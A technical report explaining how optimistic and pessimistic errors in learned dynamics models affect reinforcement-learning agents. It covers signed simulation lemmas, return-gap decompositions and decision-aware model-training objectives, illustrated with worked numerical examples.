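# Optimistic and pessimistic errors in learned dynamics models for reinforcement learning

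## Learning a model of the environment and acting on it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program or robot, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A model-based agent also fits a function to its experience that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It can use this learned dynamics model to simulate a plan before carrying it out.

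The main advantage of a learned model is that computing experience is easier than collecting real experience. On half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) matched the final performance of strong model-free algorithms with an eighth of the data that soft actor-critic needed and a 125th of what proximal policy optimization needed. The drawback is that the model's errors carry over into plans made with it. Some errors make an action look better than it is, so the agent seeks it out, while others make an action look worse, so the agent avoids it.

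Models that predict from images, or in a compressed representation of them, are usually called "world models". The term has no agreed definition, as the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) acknowledge in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, where they propose their own.

### States, policies and returns

Take a robot that has to cross a room to its charging dock. Its state is its position and heading, and its actions are to drive forward or to turn. The standard mathematical description, the Markov decision process, consists of

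- a set of states $s$ and a set of actions $a$;
- the dynamics $M(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward $R(s,a)$, here 1 on reaching the dock and 0 otherwise;
- a distribution over starting states;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects, and its expected return under dynamics $M$ is

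$$J_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, reaching the dock after ten steps is worth $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ at the start, and reaching it after twenty is worth 0.12. The robot therefore gets a higher return by taking the shorter route.

Two value functions break the return down by place. $V^\pi_M(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$. $Q^\pi_M(s,a)$ is the expected return if the robot first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards, so that

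$$Q^\pi_M(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim M(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[V^\pi_M(s')\big].$$

Occupancy records where a policy spends its time, with the same discounting:

$$d^\pi_M(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the occupancies sum to one. The expected return is the average reward under $d^\pi_M$ divided by $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first ten steps carry about 65% of the weight. Some authors omit $1-\gamma$, so their formulas differ from others by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

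Let $\hat M$ denote the learned model, $J_{\hat M}(\pi)$ the predicted return of a policy $\pi$, and $J_M(\pi)$ its real return. Most of the theory assumes that the reward function is known and that all the error is in the dynamics. This simplification is mild because the reward is a single number and so is usually easier to learn than the dynamics, as Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) note in their survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

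### The loop

Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990 combined model learning, planning and acting in one cycle, and the basic cycle has not changed since. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as repeating three steps until time runs out: collect data, update the model and update the policy.

The robot drives about, at first more or less at random, and stores every move as a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Some versions of the loop also use data from other sources. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (Vemula, Song and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version in which half the data come from the current policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution, which might be human demonstrations.

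Next the agent fits the model, nearly always by maximum likelihood. It picks the model under which the recorded transitions $\mathcal D$ were most probable:

$$\max_{\hat M} \sum_{(s,a,s') \in \mathcal{D}} \log \hat M(s' \mid s,a).$$

When there are few states and actions, the solution is a table of observed frequencies. Suppose the room has a polished strip across the middle, which the robot crosses four times in five and otherwise slides off to the left-hand wall. If ten tries produce eight crossings and two slides, the fitted probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. After only three tries, there is about an even chance ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$) that the robot has not slid yet, in which case the table gives a crossing probability of 1.

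Tables do not scale to many dimensions, so neural networks have largely replaced them. A common design outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. Its loss is the squared prediction error divided by the predicted variance, plus a term that grows with the variance. Without that term, the network could reduce its loss by predicting a huge variance everywhere. A simpler network that outputs one point and trains on squared error learns the average next state. On the polished strip, that average is a position between the far side and the wall in which the robot never ends up.

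Once it has learned a model, the agent looks for a policy with a high predicted return. Chua and colleagues use model predictive control, in which the agent searches for a good sequence of actions from the current state, carries out only the first one, and searches again at the next step. Dyna-style methods instead train a policy on simulated experience. Model-based policy optimization (MBPO), a widely used Dyna-style method, starts short simulated runs from states in the data and trains the policy on a mixture of simulated and real transitions.

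Then the robot drives across the room with its new policy, adds the results to the data, and repeats the cycle. If the model predicted that the robot would always cross the polished strip without sliding, the new policy takes the robot over the strip, the robot slides, and the next fit accounts for the slides. This corrects the error because the policy took the robot to the place where the model was wrong.

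Offline learning lacks this last step. The agent must settle on a learned policy using a fixed dataset that one or more data policies collected earlier, without trying anything in the environment. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), who introduced the offline method MOPO, point out that no further data will correct mistakes in the dynamics model, so the agent has to be careful how it uses the model away from the data.

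### What the data leave open

The likelihood depends only on the recorded transitions, so fitting cannot distinguish between two models that agree on all of those and differ everywhere else. For a state-action pair that never occurs in the data, the table of frequencies gives zero divided by zero, which makes the gap visible. A neural network still returns a prediction, and its architecture, regularisation and random starting weights determine that prediction. The data determine the model only in the covered region, which is the set of state-action pairs that occur often enough in the data.

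The region covered by a reinforcement learner's data can be narrow, because the data tend to cluster along the paths its policies take towards the goal. In classical system identification, engineers instead design test inputs to cover the whole space of states and actions. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) trained models of cartpole, the textbook task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, on data from the agent's own policies. The models' error on a grid of states spanning the whole space rose rapidly as training went on.

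This ignorance is called epistemic uncertainty, and it comes from a lack of data. The robot has it about a corner it has never entered, even if everything there is deterministic. The robot's one-in-five chance of sliding is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment and remains even after a million crossings.

Whether more data reduce epistemic uncertainty depends on which data are collected, as Young (2026) shows in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. The usual account, that more data reduce epistemic uncertainty and leave aleatoric uncertainty unchanged, omits this condition. Young's counterexample has two regions, with every training point in one and a hidden coin flip that decides what happens in the other. In the room, suppose that a carpet on the right either snags the robot's wheels or does not, with even odds, and that the robot always keeps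 left. A thousand more crossings on the left leave the uncertainty about the carpet at exactly one bit, while a single drive over the carpet removes it. If a small share of the data does fall on the carpet, the uncertainty shrinks, but the amount of data needed grows as one over that share. Reinforcement learners ordinarily face this problem because the policy determines where the data come from.

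### Ensembles and their disagreement

The variance that a single network outputs describes noise in its training data, and Chua and colleagues warn that it is arbitrary for unfamiliar inputs. They instead trained five networks, each on its own resample of the dataset, drawn with replacement and as large as the original. This approach became standard. In the region the dataset covers, the networks roughly agree because they were trained on much the same transitions. Farther out, nothing makes their predictions agree, and the spread of those predictions serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Offline methods also adopted ensembles. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes MOPO's model as an ensemble trained by maximum likelihood.

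For a numerical prediction $\hat y$ from ensemble members with parameters $\theta$, the total variance splits in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat y \mid \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric estimate}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat y \mid \theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic estimate}}.$$

The first part is the average noise that the members predict, and the second is the spread of their mean predictions. If every member makes the same error, the second part is zero. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), who set out this decomposition in *Position*, a critique of uncertainty estimates, demonstrate the problem on a synthetic curve with one steep, hard-to-learn stretch. Regularisation kept the networks from following the curve there. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low on that stretch, and its noise estimate included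 the misfit, although the data there had almost no noise.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, attributes the confusion to overly restricted model classes and holds that it disappears once the class is expressive enough. Jiménez and colleagues had already argued that regularisation introduces bias even when the class contains the true function. Their argument is stronger on this point, since nobody trains a network on limited data without some form of regularisation. Young goes further and proves that when networks fit a fixed dataset exactly, ensemble variance is noise left over from initialisation, and a training hyperparameter sets its scale. His theorems concern idealised training regimes rather than dynamics models specifically, so they give reason to distrust the absolute size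 of ensemble disagreement but do not prove that it carries no information.

Disagreement can suggest that the model may be far off at some state and action, but not in which direction, because the variance in the formula is never negative.

### The sign of an error

To give an error a direction one needs a scale of better and worse, and the value function supplies it. For a value function $V$, the signed model error at a state-action pair is

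$$\delta_V(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat M(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[V(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim M(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[V(s')\big],$$

the value of the next state that the model predicts minus the value of the one that the world delivers. If it is positive the error is optimistic, and if it is negative the error is pessimistic. The equation for $Q$ shows why this is the quantity to watch. Hold $V$ fixed, replace $M$ by $\hat M$, and the estimated worth of the action changes by exactly $\gamma\,\delta_V(s,a)$.

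In the polished strip example, suppose a model has seen three crossings and no slide. The far side is two steps from the dock and the left-hand wall is ten steps from it, over bare floor that the model predicts correctly. The far side is then worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and the wall 0.35. The model predicts a value of 0.81 for driving onto the strip. Since 20% of attempts actually end in a slide to the wall, the true value is $0.8 \times 0.81 + 0.2 \times 0.35 \approx 0.72$, and the model's error is optimistic, at about +0.09.

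Suppose the dock is now on the left-hand side, two steps from the wall and ten from the far side, while the floor and the model stay the same. The model predicts a value of 0.35, but the true value is about 0.44 because a slide now shortens the route to the dock. The same wrong prediction is now pessimistic by as much as it was optimistic before. If the dock were equally far from both sides, the signed error would be zero, although the model would be just as wrong about the physics. Whether a prediction is optimistic therefore depends on the task and, since $V$ depends on what the robot does next, on the policy.

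Authors differ on which value function to use. Yu and colleagues use the policy's value in the real environment, $V^\pi_M$, which fits the theory but is unknown to the agent. Vemula and colleagues use its value in the learned model, $V^\pi_{\hat M}$, which the agent can compute. The two choices can give the error different signs at the same state if the model is also wrong about later transitions. Under either choice, the second term of the definition depends on the real dynamics. The agent can estimate that term from recorded transitions in the covered region, but it has no data for estimating it outside that region.

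Researchers call this quantity, usually multiplied by $\gamma$, the model advantage, but sign conventions differ between papers. Wei and colleagues use the order above, so positive means optimistic. They draw on work by Modhe, Kamath and colleagues, but *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Modhe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) subtracts the model's prediction from the observed outcome, which reverses every sign. Vemula and colleagues use costs instead of rewards, so a high value in their formulas is bad.

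### Objective mismatch

Maximum likelihood training penalises a wrong next state whether or not the error changes the value, and it weights errors by how often they occur in the data rather than by their consequences. Lambert and colleagues named this problem objective mismatch. The model is trained to predict well while the policy is trained to earn reward, and a model that predicts well does not necessarily lead to a policy that earns high reward.

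Vemula and colleagues give a small example of a chain of states in which one state, B, carries a large penalty and the others carry almost none. Only the agent's action at an earlier state, A, matters. Of two candidate models, one predicts correctly everywhere except at A, and the other predicts correctly only at A. The second is better for planning, even though its prediction error is higher.

Experiments by Lambert and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained 1,000 models of cartpole and 2,400 of half-cheetah and compared each model's likelihood with the reward earned when using it for control. Higher likelihood was loosely associated with higher reward on data from expert runs, but they found no clear trend on data that spanned the whole state space. They then took one good cartpole model and altered its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without hurting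 the likelihood. Reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood on data from the agent's own policy slightly improved. Because this was a deliberate attack on a simple task, it shows that models with high likelihood but low reward exist close to good ones, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

Accuracy still matters, because a model that is right everywhere makes neither optimistic nor pessimistic errors. Theory also bounds the difference between predicted and real return in terms of the model's average error on the data and how far the policy differs from the one that collected the data. But the bound is loose. In the version that Wei and colleagues quote, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the square root of the model error is multiplied by about 127 times the largest possible reward, although no policy can earn a return of more than 10 times that reward. And because the bound limits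 the absolute difference, it treats optimistic and pessimistic errors of the same size alike.

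## The return gap, decomposed by the sign of model error

Most guarantees for learned models descend from the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 to analyse exploration. The lemma takes one policy and limits how far its return in a model can lie from its return in the real environment. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the usual form. If the agent knows the reward function, and rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, it is

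$$\big|J_{\hat M}(\pi)-J_M(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon_T$ is the largest error at any state, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and real next-state probabilities.

The model trained without any examples of the robot sliding on the polished strip predicts a crossing probability of 1 instead of 0.8 and a slide probability of 0 instead of 0.2, so $\epsilon_T = 0.4$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is 18, although no policy in the room can earn a return above 1. The model predicts a return of 0.73 for driving onto the strip, and the true return is 0.65, so the actual error is only 0.08.

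The bound is this large partly because it has to cover models that make such an error at every step, and partly because the usual proof lets errors in the probabilities add up to more than the total probability of 1. Lobel and Parr fix this weakness in the proof and get 6.4 for the same numbers. They also construct a case that attains their bound, so it can't be lowered without further assumptions. In that case, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, but the model wrongly includes a small chance of moving to a state that gives no reward. The model is therefore pessimistic at every step, and no error offsets another. If the model and the real environment are swapped, the model is optimistic at every step and the difference in return is just as large.

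The actual difference in return is usually well below such bounds. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) computed a related bound for 525 combinations of environment, policy and imperfect model, all with deterministic dynamics. The bound held every time, but at the median it was about 65 times the actual difference. In the closest cases, the difference came within about 0.1% of the bound.

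### What the absolute value hides

Whether an error is optimistic or pessimistic determines which way it pushes the robot's choice. Suppose the dock is on the right and a detour over bare floor reaches it in four steps, so the detour is worth 0.66. Crossing the strip is actually worth 0.65, but the model values it at 0.73, so the robot crosses. With the dock on the left, the same error is pessimistic, and the robot may avoid the strip when it should cross it. The bound is 18 in both rooms because it uses the error's absolute value, which is the same whether the error is optimistic or pessimistic.

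Some current training methods also use the absolute difference. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) sets up a game in which one player adjusts the model and the other searches for the policy whose predicted return differs most from its real return. The game treats underrated and overrated policies alike. This suits a simulator that has to evaluate every policy correctly, but it is stricter than necessary for choosing a policy, because underrating a bad policy does no harm if the agent would not have chosen it anyway. The paper motivates the game with agents that find artificially high scores in a simulator, which only optimistic errors can produce.

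### The signed simulation lemma

Keeping the sign takes no extra assumptions. Fix a policy $\pi$ and compare its value in the model with its real value at some state $s$. The immediate rewards are the same in both, so they cancel and leave

$$V^\pi_{\hat M}(s)-V^\pi_M(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat M}\big[V^\pi_{\hat M}(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim M}\big[V^\pi_M(s')\big]\Big].$$

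Now subtract and add $\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim M}[V^\pi_{\hat M}(s')]$, the model's value function averaged over the real next states. The right-hand side becomes

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\delta_{V^\pi_{\hat M}}(s,a)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim M}\big[V^\pi_{\hat M}(s')-V^\pi_M(s')\big].$$

The first part is the signed model error at $s$. The rest is the difference we started with, one real step later, so the same argument applies to it again, and then again at the step after that. Adding up the signed errors along the way gives

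$$J_{\hat M}(\pi)-J_M(\pi)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi_M}\big[\delta_{V^\pi_{\hat M}}(s,a)\big].$$

The predicted return minus the real return equals a constant times the average signed model error over the states the policy visits in the real environment. If a policy meets an optimistic error early and an equally weighted pessimistic error later, its predicted return is correct because the two errors cancel.

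With rewards between 0 and 1, values range over at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so each signed error has magnitude at most $\epsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma))$. Substituting this maximum at every step gives the usual lemma, but discards the direction of each error and any cancellation between errors.

The formula pairs the model's value function with the real occupancy. Adding and subtracting a different term in the proof gives the opposite pairing, the real value function with the model's occupancy. Modhe and colleagues state the lemma in general form, with the occupancy from one system and the value function from the other. Taking both from the model does not work. Suppose the robot has to cross two polished strips in a row to earn a reward of 1, a slide on either earns nothing, and there is no discounting. The real return is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ and the model predicts 1, an overestimate of 0.36. Under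 the model's value function, the error is 0.2 at each strip. In reality the robot reaches the second strip only 80% of the time, so weighting the errors by the real occupancy gives $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.36$, which matches the overestimate. In the model the robot always reaches the second strip, so weighting them by the model's occupancy gives 0.4.

In their survey, Wei and colleagues write the second decomposition below with model occupancies in both error terms, next to the model's value function. This looks like a slip in notation, since Vemula and colleagues, from whom they take the result, use real occupancies throughout.

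### The gap between two policies

The simulation lemma compares two returns of one policy. An agent choosing a policy has a different problem, since it can live with wrong predictions as long as they lead to a good choice. Let $\hat\pi$ be the learned policy and $\pi_c$ a comparison policy, which may be the data policy, an expert or the best policy there is. Adding and subtracting the predicted returns of both splits the return gap into three parts:

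$$J_M(\hat\pi)-J_M(\pi_c)=\underbrace{J_{\hat M}(\hat\pi)-J_{\hat M}(\pi_c)}_{\text{preference in the model}}-\underbrace{\big[J_{\hat M}(\hat\pi)-J_M(\hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{optimism about }\hat\pi}+\underbrace{\big[J_{\hat M}(\pi_c)-J_M(\pi_c)\big]}_{\text{optimism about }\pi_c}.$$

The learned policy's real lead in return over another policy equals its lead in the model, minus the model's overestimate of the learned policy's return, plus the model's overestimate of the other policy's return. Lobel and Parr use the same decomposition for the best real policy and the best policy in the model, but then replace both errors with their absolute values, so their final bound is twice the simulation lemma's.

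Vemula and colleagues keep the signs and apply the signed simulation lemma to each error. Their first decomposition, which they call "performance difference via planning in model", is

$$J_M(\hat\pi)-J_M(\pi_c)=J_{\hat M}(\hat\pi)-J_{\hat M}(\pi_c)-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\hat\pi}_M}\big[\delta_{V^{\hat\pi}_{\hat M}}\big]+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_c}_M}\big[\delta_{V^{\pi_c}_{\hat M}}\big].$$

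The same algebra applies to their costs and to rewards, and only the interpretation of the gap's sign changes. With rewards, which this report uses, a positive gap means that the learned policy is better.

### Three actions

A single decision illustrates the terms. An agent picks one of three actions, $a$, $b$ or $c$. Success gives a reward of 10, failure gives 0, and there is no discounting. The true probabilities of success are 0.5 for $a$, 0.8 for $b$ and 0.2 for $c$, so the true expected returns are 5, 8 and 2. The data contain only $a$, so the model's estimates for $b$ and $c$ are guesses.

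Suppose the model puts the chances at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. It predicts returns of 6, 3 and 4, and the agent picks $a$. That leaves it 3 short of $b$. Now suppose that a second model agrees about $a$ and $b$ but gives $c$ a chance of 0.9. The agent picks $c$ and ends up 6 short of $b$. Turning the decomposition round, so that it gives the shortfall, accounts for both numbers:

| | Pessimism on $b$ | Preference in the model for the chosen action | Optimism on the chosen action | Real shortfall against $b$ |
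|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, agent picks $a$ | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 |
| Model 2, agent picks $c$ | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 − 6 + 7 = 6 |

With Model 1, the pessimistic error causes the return gap. The agent would pick $b$ if the model rated it correctly at 8, or at any value above 6, so a pessimistic error of less than 2 would have been harmless. Model 1 also overrates $c$ by 2, but this has no effect because its rating of 4 is still below 6.

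With Model 2, correcting $b$ alone does not help, because the agent still prefers $c$ at 9 to $b$ at 8. Correcting $c$ alone moves the agent to $a$ and halves the shortfall. Only correcting both gets it to $b$.

Model 2 also ranks $c$ above $a$, although $a$ is actually better. Such reversals occur outside toy examples too. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, when policies can vary continuously, any two transition models disagree about the order of some pair of policies, apart from trivial and equivalent cases. The theorem does not establish whether an agent will encounter such a pair.

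### Errors that cancel

In the three-action example, each policy goes to a different place, so every error affects only one policy. In larger problems, policies can overlap, and a model can then be badly wrong about both policies' returns but still right about the difference between them. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, derive this from the same identity, which they describe as the difference of two standard simulation identities. They split each policy's error into a component shared by both policies and a remainder specific to that policy. The shared component affects the ranking only to the extent that the policies spend their time in different places. An error that is the same everywhere has no effect on the ranking, because each policy's occupancies add up to one.

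They also tested how well a model ranks policies. For each of two simulated locomotion tasks, cheetah-run and walker-walk, they trained 45 policies with three standard model-free algorithms and fitted an ensemble of five dynamics models to 500,000 transitions. The rank correlation between predicted and real returns (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings) was 0.96 on cheetah-run and 0.80 on walker-walk. If there are no ties, about 98% and 90% of policy pairs were in the right order.

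The two tasks reached this result for different reasons. On cheetah-run, predicted returns ranged from 41 to 112 and real returns from 40 to 116, so the model was quite accurate. On walker-walk, the highest predicted return was 137 and the highest real return was 171, so the model was too pessimistic for the highest returns. Cancellation between the policies' errors mattered much more on walker-walk. For checkpoints of the same training run, the error in the predicted difference in return was 11% of the two policies' combined absolute errors, compared with 67% on cheetah-run.

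One would expect related policies to share more errors, which cancel when their predicted returns are compared. This held on walker-walk, where the model reversed the order of 4.4% of pairs from the same run and 19.1% of pairs from different random seeds. On cheetah-run, however, errors cancelled slightly less within a run than between runs. All 45 policies had learned in the real environment, and none was found by searching the model for a high predicted return, so the good rankings are weak evidence about policies found that way.

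### One value function for both errors

In the first decomposition, the error along the comparison policy's path depends on $V^{\pi_c}_{\hat M}$, the comparison policy's value in the model. If the comparison policy is an expert or the best policy, the agent does not have it and cannot compute that value. Vemula and colleagues therefore derive a second decomposition that uses only $\hat V = V^{\hat\pi}_{\hat M}$, the learned policy's value in the model, and the matching action values $\hat Q = Q^{\hat\pi}_{\hat M}$.

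For the learned policy they use the signed simulation lemma as before. What remains is the difference between $\hat V$ and the comparison policy's real value. At a state $s$, let the comparison policy choose the action. Then

$$\hat V(s)-V^{\pi_c}_M(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_c}\Big[\hat V(s)-\hat Q(s,a)+\gamma\,\delta_{\hat V}(s,a)\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_c,\;s'\sim M}\big[\hat V(s')-V^{\pi_c}_M(s')\big].$$

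Again the last part is the original difference one real step later, this time along the comparison policy's path. Repeating the step and putting everything together gives "performance difference via advantage in model":

$$J_M(\hat\pi)-J_M(\pi_c)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_c}_M}\big[\hat V(s)-\hat Q(s,a)\big]-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\hat\pi}_M}\big[\delta_{\hat V}\big]+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_c}_M}\big[\delta_{\hat V}\big].$$

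$\hat V(s)-\hat Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent would lose, according to the model, by taking the comparison policy's action once and then going back to the learned policy. The average of this loss over the states the comparison policy visits in the real environment replaces the difference between two full returns in the model. If the learned policy is optimal in the model, no single action can improve on it there, so this loss is never negative.

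When the model is exact, both error terms vanish and only the preference remains. The decomposition then reduces to the performance difference lemma (Sham Kakade and John Langford, 2002), a standard tool for comparing two policies in one environment. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) states and proves the lemma's discounted form in an appendix.

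Both error terms now contain the same function $\delta_{\hat V}$, so they merge into one sum:

$$J_M(\hat\pi)-J_M(\pi_c)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_c}_M}\big[\hat V(s)-\hat Q(s,a)\big]+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\Big[d^{\pi_c}_M(s,a)-d^{\hat\pi}_M(s,a)\Big]\,\delta_{\hat V}(s,a).$$

The first decomposition does not allow this, because its two errors use different value functions and can differ even at the same state and action.

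### Optimistic on the data, pessimistic elsewhere

The merged sum weights each signed error by the comparison policy's occupancy minus the learned policy's. Suppose the comparison policy spends 30% of its discounted time at a state-action pair and the learned policy spends 10%. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an optimistic error of 1 at that pair adds $9 \times 0.2 = 1.8$ to the sum, and a pessimistic error of the same size subtracts 1.8. Swapping the occupancies reverses the sign of both contributions. An error therefore favours the learned policy if it is positive where the comparison policy goes more often, or negative where the learned policy goes more often.

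When the comparison policy is the data policy, this becomes the rule that a model should be optimistic on the data and pessimistic elsewhere. Wei and colleagues read the decomposition this way and see it as a recipe for training the model and the policy together. The rule is slightly too simple, because the effect of an error depends on the difference between the two occupancies. If the learned policy visits a well-covered pair much more often than the data policy did, the favourable sign there is negative, even though the pair is in the data. At a pair that neither policy reaches, the sign does not affect the gap. If the learned policy behaves almost like the data policy, all the weights are small and the model's errors hardly matter, whatever their signs.

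Ariq and Ahmad give an argument that bounds this effect. Because the weights add up to zero, the sum is at most the spread between the highest and lowest signed error times the total variation distance between the two occupancies, which is the share of discounted time that the policies spend in different places. If the signed errors lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and the policies differ in a tenth of their time, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the errors change the gap by at most 0.9. Methods that keep a policy close to its data limit the damage from both optimistic and pessimistic errors, but they also limit how far the policy can improve.

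The rule also assumes that the comparison policy is the data policy. When it is not, the error on the data has to be related to the error under the comparison policy's occupancy. Vemula and colleagues do this with a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between how often the comparison policy visits a state-action pair and how often the exploration distribution does. In an appendix, they bound the comparison policy's average error from above by the average error on the exploration data times this coefficient. This is valid for quantities that are never negative, but signed errors can break it. If the error is −1 everywhere and the coefficient is 2, the supposed upper bound is −2, which is below the true average of −1. Their training loss, which is based on the decomposition, uses the absolute value of the error. This makes the inequality valid again, but it also treats optimism and pessimism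 alike.

### Changing the model does not change the gap

The left-hand side of the decomposition contains only real returns, so it does not depend on the model if both policies stay fixed. Making the model more pessimistic about the learned policy therefore improves the error terms and lowers the preference by the same amount.

The three actions show this. Treat $c$ as the learned policy and compare it with $a$, the action in the data. The real gap is $2 - 5 = -3$. With one decision, each policy's occupancy is 1 on its own action and 0 on the others, and the factors in $\gamma$ drop out. The second decomposition then gives the following for four different models:

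| Predicted chances for $a$ and $c$ | Preference for $c$ over $a$ | Effect of the error on $c$ | Effect of the error on $a$ | Real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.2 (exact) | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 (Model 1) | −2 | −2 | +1 | −3 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 (Model 2) | +3 | −7 | +1 | −3 |
| 0.6 and 0 (pessimistic on $c$) | −6 | +2 | +1 | −3 |

Treating the terms as causes would therefore be wrong. Of Model 1's shortfall of 3 against $b$, optimism on $a$ accounts for 1. But if the model rated $a$ correctly at 5, the sum would be $5 - 2 + 0$, which is still 3, and the agent would still pick $a$. Changing the model improves the real return only if it changes the agent's policy.

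The signs of the errors give a sufficient condition for improvement. If the learned policy is at least as good as the data policy inside the model, the preference is zero or more. If the weighted sum of the errors is also zero or more, the real gap is at least as large as the preference, so the learned policy is at least as good as the data policy in the real environment too. Model 2 fails the condition for $c$ because the errors sum to −6 and outweigh a preference of 3. In the last row of the table, both errors have the favourable sign. Since the real gap is −3, such a model cannot rank $c$ above $a$. The errors add 3, so the preference has to be −6.

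The condition is not necessary, since unfavourable errors do no harm if the preference in the model is large enough to outweigh them. The condition is also hard to check, because the errors that need to be pessimistic are mostly in regions that the learned policy visits but the data do not cover. The signs must also hold for the agent's final policy. In a multi-step problem, each change of policy alters both the occupancies and the value function that defines the signs, so a model that was pessimistic about one policy may be optimistic about the next.

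Even when the condition holds, it protects the agent only against doing worse than the data policy. With the last model in the table and $b$ still rated at 3, the agent picks $a$. Its return equals the data policy's but is 3 less than the return from $b$. If the comparison is with $b$ instead, an optimistic error on $b$ would have been the favourable one, even though $b$ never occurs in the data.

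## Training objectives that make a model optimistic on data and pessimistic elsewhere

Optimistic errors on the data and pessimistic errors elsewhere favour the learned policy, so one could try to train a model to make them. Wei and colleagues propose this in their survey of decision-aware training, which means fitting the model with an objective that takes account of how the policy will use it. Their recipe is to maximise

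$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D,\;s'\sim\hat M}\big[\hat V(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\hat\pi}_{\hat M},\;s'\sim\hat M}\big[\hat V(s')\big],$$

where $\hat V$ is again the learned policy's value in the model. This raises the predicted value of the next state after recorded actions and lowers it along the path that the learned policy takes in the model.

The objective comes from the two error terms of the return-gap identity. If $\hat V$ stays fixed, only the predicted value in each signed error depends on the model, so leaving out the real value does not change which model is best. The objective also replaces the learned policy's real occupancy with its occupancy in the model, which the agent can simulate.

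The identity holds for every model, including an exact one, and gives only the effect of the signs of a model's errors on the return gap. Those signs depend on how the model was trained. The identity therefore can't establish that the learned model is optimistic on its data and pessimistic outside it, although Wei and colleagues describe it that way elsewhere in the survey.

The objective also has no natural stopping point. Once the weighted errors add up to zero or more, the model does not overestimate how much the learned policy improves on the data policy. Raising the sum further only makes the estimate more cautious than necessary.

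### Why the objective needs an anchor

The signed objective takes states and actions from the data but next states from the model, so it does not depend on where the recorded transitions led. A model that predicts the robot will go straight to the dock after every recorded action would score very well.

The three actions from the previous section show what goes wrong. Success gives a reward of 10, and the true chances of success are 0.5 for $a$, 0.8 for $b$ and 0.2 for $c$. Suppose the data policy picked $a$ and $c$ half the time each, and the agent currently picks $a$. Writing $p_a$ and $p_c$ for the model's chances of success, the objective is

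$$(5p_a+5p_c)-10p_a=5p_c-5p_a.$$

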